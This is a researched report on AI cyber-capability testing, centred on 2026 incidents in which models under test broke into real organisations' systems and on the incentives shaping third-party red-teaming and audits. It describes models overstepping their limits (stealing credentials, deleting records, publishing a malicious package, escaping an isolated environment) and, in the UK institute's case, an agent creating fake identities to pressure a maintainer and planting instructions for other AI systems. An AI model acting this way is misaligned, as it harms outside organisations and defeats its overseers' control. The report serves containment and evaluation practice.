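Keeping tasks secret doesn't stop them from becoming too easy. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that some recent models had solved most of the company's individual tasks, including hard ones, while no model tested had solved any of its scenarios. Neither result helps much in comparing the best models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the industry was redesigning its tests, and American agencies had a deadline of 1 August to set up a classified process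 for measuring advanced models. Outsiders will be able to check even less of that process than of Irregular's secret testing.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a different way to stop models from relying on memory. Irregular tests models on real phones, routers, databases and other software that it hosts. When testing whether models can discover flaws, it uses up-to-date systems and doesn't plant any flaws, so there should be no published solution to remember. Every model starts from the same position with the same objective, and again proves success by finding a hidden string.

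Nobody knows the solution to these challenges in advance, so Irregular estimates how difficult each one is and revises the estimate after seeing what models do. It also looks for partial progress. For example, testers install an app with an unusual name on a phone. If that name appears in the output of a model that should have access only to the browser, the model has probably obtained information it shouldn't have. In one phone challenge, a model combined several flaws in a new way to reach private data. Irregular is reporting the flaws it finds to the companies responsible.

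These tests are hard to repeat, even for Irregular. Once a manufacturer fixes a flaw, the challenge changes, and once somebody publishes the details, later models can learn them. Irregular therefore warns against comparing one model's result from June with another's from September, even if both were tested on the same versions of the software. An outsider with full access a year later would in effect be running a different test.

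A government institute could hold a copy of the private scenarios and rerun a sample without telling the developer which tasks it had chosen. That would check Irregular's scoring without publishing the answers. Irregular could also publish challenges it no longer uses. It promised in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* to explain one private challenge in full, which would let other researchers judge whether they agree with Irregular about what counts as "hard".

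## The 2026 tests in which AI models reached real organisations' systems

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during Irregular's hacking tests. The models were meant to attack only simulated companies on closed networks, but the networks had a working internet connection, and nobody noticed for months.

### How Anthropic found the incidents

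Anthropic started its search because of a separate break-in that did not involve Irregular. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its test environments and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI describes the environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing software packages through an internal server. The models combined weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems and in Hugging Face's to obtain the test answers. In Irregular's tests, the models didn't have to escape because the connection was already open.

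Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company checked 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and by the next day it had found three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed the break-in. On 29 July Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's models. Irregular, which had built the tests, seems to have learned of the problem from a customer.

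In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. The AI agent that did the first search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator that has since agreed to investigate. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

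### The harm to outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI published their own accounts. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Meta confirmed its case in the first week of August. Google was the last to disclose its case, according to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

| Developer and model | What the model did to outsiders | When the public learned |
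|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a company, reached a live database, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | 30 July |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a security company's database | 30 July |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | 30 July |
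| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | 9 September |
| OpenAI | Broke into a website with the same name as the test's fictional target | By 5 August |
| Meta | Broke into an outside company's service | First week of August |
| Google, Gemini | Broke into three companies' systems | 18 September |

Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 case the most damaging of its first three. In four runs, the model attacked the same company, whose database held several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's July account didn't mention that the model had downloaded user data in bulk or deleted records. Anthropic added both details in September, so the first reports of such incidents may understate the damage.

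Other developers' models may also have attacked the same company. Irregular says that different models attacked the real domain that matched its fictional company, and that this incident involved "a few of our customers". Willison (2026), a programmer, quotes OpenAI's description of its own case, which has the same cause.

The malicious package was publicly available for about an hour before the software registry's security systems removed it. In that time, it reached a company the model had not targeted, whose scanner automatically installed new packages to check them for malware. The scanner leaked credentials, and the model used them to go further into the company's systems. A tester can't limit this kind of harm by choosing a harmless target, since anyone on the internet might install the package.

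Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any affected organisation was considering legal action and whether police had contacted them about possible computer misuse offences. None answered those questions.

### Why the models attacked real systems

In its prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. When Claude came across a real company, it therefore had some reason to treat the company as part of the exercise, especially as test builders add realistic details on purpose. Anthropic also gave Claude a fictional scenario and a hidden string to find, but didn't list the systems it could attack. The consultants at the bank had agreed such a list before they started. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

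The fictional company name caused some of the attacks. Irregular had invented a company for its scenario about a malicious employee, and gave the models its name and its internal addresses in the simulation. In the vast majority of runs, the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they attacked the real domain with the same name. Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to anyone, but the check missed this domain because it was little known. The real site also lacked several common protections, so most leading models could break into it easily.

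Testers can avoid such clashes by using web addresses that end in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that no real site can use them. But a model would probably identify the company as fictional from such an address, which would make the test less realistic.

The name clash doesn't explain the other cases. Mythos 5 published its package because a document in the simulation had instructions for staff to install a package that didn't exist on the public registry. The research model couldn't reach its intended target and searched the internet for alternatives. These cases all involved an open internet connection, and the explanations for it are not entirely consistent.

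Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which suggests that the two firms had different ideas about the setup. It also blames a "misconfiguration" that neither firm knew about, which suggests that nobody wanted the connection. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but also that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test. Perhaps Irregular allowed access for some purposes and nobody checked which machines could use it.

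A simple check would have worked whatever the reason. Before each run, a machine inside the test environment could have tried to contact an outside address, and the tester could have cancelled the run if the address responded. Anthropic lists checking internet access before a test among the precautions both firms could have taken.

Constantin argues that one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four developers separately losing control of their models would reveal more about the models. That is a good reason not to count the four announcements as independent warnings, but whether the models behaved acceptably once they were online is a separate question.

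### Whether the models were only mistaken

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It argued that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew much of this and said it shouldn't have drawn strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them.

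The change came from further experiments, in which researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence the models saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on what Mythos 5 did, though it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had simply mistaken the internet for a simulation, the clearer evidence should have stopped the attack. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system.

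Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue, and recklessness, which means continuing the task even when this could cause harm.

Opus 4.7 was reckless in a different way. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned this. The model went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. That result supports Anthropic's view that a statement of scope would have helped, at least with that model.

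The research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real. In July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. But when researchers reran the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so the original stop may have been luck.

Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test, so the figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

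These findings weaken one of Irregular's arguments. The firm says the name-clash incident shows nothing notable about any model's behaviour, because all leading models can break into a poorly protected site. That is a fair point about skill, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real.

The models ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its released products, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic says the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Ordinary users are therefore much less likely to see this behaviour.

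### Irregular's post-mortem and its critics

*This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that Irregular published its post-mortem on 14 August. Irregular admitted human error over the company name and said that an unauthorised attack was hard to spot in records full of authorised ones. It said it had disabled the affected test, reviewed the relevant logs and fixed the problem. It also promised more manual review of what models do, a team to challenge its assumptions about containment, clearer agreements with customers on how each test is set up, and a fresh check of company names before every run.

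The most important omission is the number of incidents. Centers reports that security researchers criticised this omission. A week before the post-mortem, Martin asked Irregular whether any other customers had the same problem, and a spokesperson said only that the investigation was continuing. After Google's announcement in September, Irregular confirmed that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. If those developers included Google, Irregular knew of a fourth customer when it declined to answer Martin.

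Irregular wrote in the post-mortem that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but elsewhere it referred to "some of the relevant parties". The second wording was accurate, because Google had not yet confirmed anything publicly. Confidentiality may have prevented Irregular from naming Google, but Irregular could have said that not every affected customer had commented publicly.

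Irregular's explanation of the cause is also hard to reconcile with what customers reported. Irregular says the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Both could be true if Irregular counts only the name clash, or uses "scenario" for a whole set of tests, but readers can't tell which. The cause matters because a single faulty scenario is easy to retire, while a fault in how the firm connects its test networks could affect every test it runs.

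The Record quoted two critics of the post. Woodward, a professor, objected to where Irregular placed its statement that it had no evidence that a customer's systems had been breached. The statement is probably true, but Irregular's customers are AI developers and the models broke into other organisations, so a quick reader might think nobody had been breached. Zack Korman, who runs an AI cyber security company, called the post "such an embarrassing post-mortem".

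Irregular's promises would be hard for an outsider to check because it doesn't say how much more manual review it will do, who will sit on the new team or when the changes will be complete. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* likewise found few details on what the firm had fixed. Irregular has good reason to keep the victims' names and the full transcripts private, since they could help other attackers. But it could have published the number of affected runs and the dates the connection opened and closed without helping anyone break in.

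Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that Irregular didn't plan to restore internet access until it had a new process for containing models. This is the clearest safety measure, but the post-mortem, published a week later, doesn't mention it and defends controlled access.

Irregular also told Martin that it was writing a white paper on how to run cyber tests safely, and repeated the promise in the post-mortem. It doesn't appear to have published the paper by early December 2026.

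Security specialists disagree about how much the industry needs to learn. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thought testers could follow every existing best practice and still need new ones. Mittelsteadt is right about the Irregular cases, and Irregular itself says better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents. Fredrikson's view fits the Hugging Face break-in better, because OpenAI had isolated its models and they still got out.

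### How often rare failures happen

Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it runs many simulations, and the chance of an incident grows with each one. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent.

| Independent runs | Chance of at least one incident at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one incident at 1 in 100,000 |
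|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 39% |

A typical evaluation involves thousands of simulations or more, so at the higher rate Irregular could expect an incident every few evaluations. A tenfold improvement would make incidents less frequent but would not eliminate them.

The public record also allows a rough estimate of how many advanced simulations Irregular has carried out, a total it has not published. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, and at least one more each for OpenAI, Meta and Google makes at least ten. If ten runs went wrong at a rate below 1 in 10,000, Irregular must have carried out more than 100,000 advanced simulations. That is possible for a firm with four customers this large. But Irregular doesn't define "advanced" or say whether it counts four runs against the same company as one incident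 or four, so the true rate per run could be higher.

The assumption that runs are independent is also doubtful, because a clash of names affects every run of the same scenario. This is why one company had so many break-ins. Suppose that one scenario in 100 has a serious flaw, and that 1 per cent of runs of a flawed scenario cause an incident. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000. If the tester spreads 5,000 runs evenly over 100 scenarios, the chance of at least one incident is about 33 per cent. If all 5,000 runs use one randomly chosen scenario, the chance is 1 per cent, but if that scenario has the flaw, the tester can expect about 50 incidents.

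Checking each scenario before its first run is therefore more useful than the overall rate suggests, and reading a sample of records afterwards is less useful. If 10 of 100,000 runs went wrong and staff read the records of 1,000 runs chosen at random, they would have slightly less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten.

Irregular compares its monitoring problem to finding a needle in a "highly suspicious haystack", because ordinary security software flags most of what a model does in a hacking test. This is a problem for software that classifies actions as malicious or harmless, but monitoring network traffic is easier. If a test shouldn't have internet access, any traffic to an outside address is a fault, whatever its purpose. Each of Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an alarm could have stopped most of the activity.

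Testers have to block the connection itself, because they could not prove by repeated runs alone that an environment was safe enough. To keep the chance of any incident in 100,000 runs below 5 per cent, the incident rate would have to be no higher than about 1 in 2 million runs. By the rule used for the bank's retest, showing this would take nearly 6 million runs without an incident.

### The UK AI Security Institute's own incident

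The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the same month. The main difference, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, is that AISI gave the models internet access on purpose. AISI wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do and had also switched off the developers' filters.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

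| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

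The 8 per cent is hundreds of times Irregular's figure, but the two rates measure different things. AISI designed its tests to include internet access and counted failed attempts. Its runs were also few and not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind, so it may have made the later incidents more likely.

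AISI reports several causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond its task. This made the behaviour more likely but doesn't fully explain it, because some agents with correct instructions did the same. Nobody had told the agents to limit their internet use or to avoid deceiving people. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

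The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security staff didn't discover it until 28 July, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through an anonymity network. They stopped the runs within an hour. The discovery supports the case for monitoring network traffic, and the three-day delay shows why somebody needs to watch it live.

AISI published its report on 4 August, with the number of runs and actions for each model involved. It did not have to protect customers as Irregular did, but the report shows how much a tester can disclose without publishing a method of attack. AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened controls on internet access, added monitoring of tests as they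 run and changed how it designs tests and their environments, but some security work remained.

Later in October, AISI published a separate investigation into why Mythos 5 had attacked the open-source project. It makes sense to treat the incident as both a security failure and a question about the model, since better network controls wouldn't explain why the model deceived people.

### New guidance on containment and disclosure

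On 12 November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests of AI models' hacking skills and of AI that organisations want to use in cyber defence. It doesn't cover systems already in everyday use. The guidance focuses on tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and on tests with weakened safeguards. Irregular's tests would fit both descriptions.

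Its main advice is to plan for a model that goes beyond its task. The organisation first writes a threat model of how the agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. The attacker in this threat model is the AI model under test, whereas at the bank it was a fraudster. A tester who had written one for Irregular's scenario would have had to ask what the AI model might do if it couldn't reach its target.

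The Directorate also recommends giving agents few permissions, and credentials that expire quickly and are easy to revoke. This would limit the damage if an agent copied one of the tester's passwords. It wouldn't have protected the outside companies, because the models took those companies' own credentials, so the tester still needs to restrict the network. The tester should also rehearse an emergency shutdown, because a stop button is of little use if the agent has left a program running on a machine the button doesn't control.

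The guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The Irregular cases support this, since the prompts gave Claude false information about its environment and Mythos 5 continued despite strong evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic also found that one kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

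Much of the guidance is for the senior staff who authorise such tests. This is useful because the precautions missing in Irregular's case involved two companies, and each could assume the other had checked the connection. An executive who has to approve the test can ask both companies for evidence that one of them checked it.

American agencies had published similar advice in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for advanced AI and sets out ten practices. It recommends allowing network access only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway, and using each test machine only once. Single-use machines would prevent an agent from leaving files on a machine for the next agent, although AISI's agents left their files on a public website. The agencies also advise testers to expect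 that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

Three of the ten practices concern disclosure. The agencies advise testers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. All ten practices are voluntary, so a tester that told only its customers would not break any rule in the document. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. An open internet connection that no model had used would probably qualify. If Irregular had found and reported such a connection in January, its customers could have checked their own tests before any of the later break-ins.

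## How payment, scope and confidentiality shape the findings

A client usually pays for a test, decides what it covers and controls the report. All three can affect what the testers find and what the public learns. Outsiders can rarely watch a commercial test, so most of the evidence about these effects comes from interviews and from experiments that vary the testers' instructions.

### Pressure on testers

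For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions. The other 15 interviews, which averaged 46 minutes, were with six staff at technology companies, five university researchers, two people on government projects and two testers at firms that do this work under contract.

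Both contract testers said they had come under pressure to hold back. One recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders, or "blue team", win to avoid trouble later. The other tested weather prediction software. At first, leaders liked the fake disasters his team made it produce and thought they might help promote it on social media. When the team got into the system behind the software and showed that the defenders couldn't repair the weakness, the leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

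Ren and colleagues attribute much of this to timing. Testing usually began after the software was finished, sometimes just before release, so a serious finding meant expensive changes and a delay. Companies' own staff described similar friction. One tester of a virtual try-on app mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Hiring an outside firm therefore doesn't create this pressure and may reduce it, because a firm can survive losing one client more easily than an employee can survive losing a job.

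The university researchers worked more systematically and chose risks from their own expertise or from published work. Two of them said that testers in universities report their findings to regulators. Testers in industry more often took their targets from managers, clients or developers. At one social media platform, four people each watched for a different part of a keyword list, and their discussions never went beyond it. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant on safety because it expected regulators to ignore all but the worst offenders.

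Few testers in either group knew much about the people who would use the system. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were protecting, they gave answers as vague as "teenagers" or "consumers". One reason is that testing happens late, which leaves no time to study users and change the design. Another is that companies ask experts to stand in for users. Psychologists advised one company on a therapy chatbot, but the questionnaires they used in clinics confused or annoyed people when a chatbot asked the questions. Knowing the users matters for security too, because at the bank, the harm from a false fraud-line number depended on which customers would believe it.

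### How researchers choose and judge their tests

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who work with collections of test prompts meant to make a language model misbehave. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry. Twelve had created their own collections and ten had reused existing ones.

Participants who reused data also adopted its creators' idea of harm. One found that a popular collection mostly repeated the same harmful actions in different words. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a benchmark because he disagreed with their labels. Participants who started from scratch made their own choices, and one team writing prompts about social stigma kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. Nineteen of the 22 participants focused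 on single questions and answers, although a model that refuses a direct request may comply during a long conversation.

Judging the answers was also difficult. A model might agree to explain how to build a bomb and then give fictional instructions that wouldn't work. A researcher measuring the model's willingness would count this as a success, but one measuring the danger would not, so the two could report different success rates from the same answers. Many participants left such decisions to another model because there were too many answers for people to read. One participant had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. None of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on their red teaming.

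Studies of this size can show that something happens and help explain why, but they can't show how common it is. Ren and colleagues found that both of their contract testers faced pressure. If only 22 per cent of contract testers faced such pressure, two picked at random would both face it about 5 per cent of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The sample also wasn't random, because the researchers recruited online and through participants' contacts. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and all worked in China, so the findings may not apply to a firm like Trail of Bits.

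Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looked for interviewees who had published data or papers, which favours academics. Only 3 of the 16 industry practitioners they invited agreed to an interview, compared with 19 of the 60 others. They also excluded work on security exploits. Their study is therefore good evidence of how young researchers test chatbots for harmful content, but it provides little evidence about consultancies.

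### How the instructions change the result

For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They found that the instructions differed in 13 ways, including length and how precisely they named the risk, and then ran an experiment to test whether such differences matter.

The researchers took instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. They rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Another model judged the answers, 20,812 of which were usable. The attacker and its method stayed the same, so only the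 instructions changed for a given target.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the risk | Broad 18.3%, medium 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | Without 14.4%, with 21.7% |
| Definition of the harm | Without 18.7%, with 15.1% |

Some differences are larger than the averages suggest. On the most heavily guarded model, 13.9 per cent of attacks succeeded when the instructions covered physical harm in general, but only 5.3 per cent when they specified making a particular poison. A client who saw only the second figure would think the model much safer. But the higher rate doesn't necessarily come from a better test, because a broad instruction lets the attacker choose easier and less serious harms.

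Feffer and colleagues also compared how the choice of harm and the choice of model affect an attack's success. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17 per cent, the first change would raise the rate to about 20 per cent and the second to about 21 per cent. The kind of harm testers look for therefore matters almost as much as the model they test. But all the factors in the analysis together explained only about a tenth of the variation in results, so much also depends on the individual attack.

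The effects of examples and definitions are less certain than the table suggests. Feffer and colleagues compared organisations whose original instructions included them with organisations whose instructions didn't, instead of adding or removing them. There were only five original sets of instructions. The same patterns appeared when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker or the target. No people acted as attackers, so the experiment can't show how much wording would affect Trail of Bits' engineers or Gray Swan's competitors. An experienced tester might ignore a badly written brief or ask the client what it meant.

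### Whether paid testing favours the client

Critics of paid testing argue that when a client pays the testers, sets the scope, controls access and decides what to publish, the findings will tend to be favourable or narrow, and that these are the findings the public will see. Each part of this argument needs separate evidence.

Payment is the most obvious concern. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that even if a fee doesn't depend on the result, the tester may think that future work does. They cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals despite regular audits, as warnings about auditors who rely on large clients. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. A tester would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15 per cent, which would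 be hard for a firm that works mainly for the few leading AI developers. The incentive exists, but there is little direct evidence that it has changed AI test results, apart from the case of the two contract testers in China.

The evidence on scope is better, because Feffer and colleagues measured its effect. A narrow scope is often sensible, as it was at the bank, and misleads people only when they think the result covers more than it does. Brundage and colleagues describe how an audit can correctly find that a developer's main product is well protected while an untested preview version for business partners has far weaker controls.

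Restricted access limits what testers can find even when nobody wants to influence them. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators usually get a few weeks or less, and often can only send a model questions and read its answers. Some developers have changed a model during a test without warning. Developers can also decide whom to invite next time, which gives even unpaid evaluators a reason to soften criticism.

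When clients choose which reports to publish, the public can be misled even if every report is accurate. Suppose firms carry out 100 tests, half with good results and half with bad, and clients publish 40 per cent of the good results and 10 per cent of the bad. The public would see 20 good reports and 5 bad ones, and might conclude that 80 per cent of systems are safe. Nobody knows the real percentages, because the contracts are usually confidential and developers sometimes don't name the evaluator.

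But critical findings do reach the public, as Trail of Bits' safetensors report and Gray Swan's results for Reflection AI show. METR (2025), a review of how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss model, criticizes OpenAI for not sharing its risk thresholds, even though the report went through a publication review before release. So the argument is right about incentives, but it doesn't justify dismissing every paid report.

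### Reputation, repeat business and access

Defenders of paid testing reply that a firm that misses serious flaws will lose its reputation. This deterrent works best when outsiders can check the work, as they can with a published code review but not with the bank's private report. Even a public failure may be hard to judge, as when Irregular's post-mortem left out the number of incidents.

Repeat business can also reward testers for finding flaws. A bank that wants to stop fraud has good reason to rehire a firm that found a dangerous weakness before launch. This applies to private tests that a client commissions for its own use, but less so when the client wants a report to show to regulators or customers, because a clean result is then worth more to the client. A firm that sells a filter along with its tests, as Robust Intelligence did, also has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

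The strongest argument for paid testing is that unpaid outsiders often can't do the work at all. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, got no response and left those models out. A contractor can see a model before release and with its safeguards off, so even a partly compromised test may reveal something that a fully independent one would miss. It is difficult to keep that access while making testers less dependent on the developer.

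### METR's non-profit evaluations

METR, the independent evaluator investigating Anthropic's incidents, takes no money from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations, including from the UK AI Security Institute, and refuses any from staff of leading AI companies. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from developers. METR studies whether developers might lose control of their models, so it wouldn't replace a consultancy that protects a bank's AI assistant.

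METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped negotiate the agreements, describes private reports for the companies and one public report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. That conclusion is unflattering to the companies, so the report is good evidence that an evaluator can have deep access and still publish unwelcome findings.

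METR (2026) also criticised a company by name when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case rested on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

But METR still needs developers' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 sets of model evaluations. Only three took place without the developer's involvement, all of them on Chinese models that anyone can download. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that for unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer they are working with. Outsiders may therefore never hear about an assessment that METR began but didn't publish.

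### Audits with levels of assurance

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had not meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless count one of METR's later reviews of Anthropic among the first real audits of a leading AI developer. They place it at the lowest of four proposed levels, which are meant to show readers how far they can trust a conclusion.

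| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, mostly through questions and answers, and some internal information | Yes |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the models' inner workings, internal safety documents, and staff in interviews | Expected by mid-2026 |
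| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any area of concern | No |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Models, hardware and management, in enough depth to detect deliberate deception | No |

A level 1 auditor must trust much of what the company says and could miss a deliberate lie. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for leading AI systems, and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and to count an unjustified refusal of access against it. An audit's conclusion would expire when the system changed significantly, as the bank's assistant did when it got a new model.

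The proposal would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, and require audit firms to disclose their financial ties and keep audits separate from consulting. Under these rules, Gray Swan would have to disclose Kolter's role at OpenAI when it audited OpenAI's models, and any firm that sold a developer a filter would have trouble auditing that developer as well. A supervisory body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

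Payment remains the weak point of the proposal. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers or a fund run by a regulator could pay the auditors, but they call for more research before choosing a model. They wanted progress on this by the end of 2026. Independent auditors are also scarce, because many of the best-qualified experts hold shares in AI companies. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain work if audits became common. That is a reason to check whether the higher levels justify their cost, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

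### Legal protection for outside researchers

Both METR's approach and the audit proposal depend on a developer granting access to outsiders. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed protecting researchers who test released models without an invitation. Many developers' terms of service forbid attempts to make a model misbehave, so researchers who look for flaws risk losing their accounts or being sued.

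Their proposal has a legal and a technical part. Developers would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that followed their rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. To stop criminals from claiming the same protection, a trusted university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance, or developers could offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

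Longpre and colleagues report that fear of account suspension leads some researchers to avoid studying the most serious risks or to share results only with close contacts. They also say that access programmes favour people who know the company's staff. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common the problems are. The authors also have an interest in the outcome because they do this kind of research themselves. One of them co-wrote the article they cite on researchers losing their accounts.

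This protection would give outsiders control over what they test and publish, which a paid tester often lacks, but it wouldn't give them pay or access to unreleased models and internal records. A developer's promise also couldn't protect a researcher whose test damaged somebody else's system. Brundage and colleagues support a similar protection that would also cover auditors and would depend on good practice, so careless testers would still be liable. The two proposals complement each other because outsiders could check a released product for flaws that an auditor had missed or agreed not to mention.

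### Conflicts of interest in universities

Academic researchers' salaries don't usually depend on pleasing an AI developer, but many researchers rely on companies in other ways. Four of the nine researchers on Feffer and colleagues' study of red-teaming instructions work at Google, which also helped to fund it, and a Google model judged the attacks. Another funder was PwC, which sells auditing and advice. The researchers disclose all this, and nothing in the results obviously favours Google. But they haven't yet named the commercial model they tested, so readers can't tell whether it belongs to a funder.

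Ties between academic researchers and companies are common. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified 107 datasets and projects while looking for people to interview. Of these, 34 were joint work between universities and companies, compared with 39 from universities alone. The study's lead author works at IBM, and another author did the research during an internship there. A student who hopes for a job at an AI developer may hesitate to embarrass it, even if the university pays for the research.

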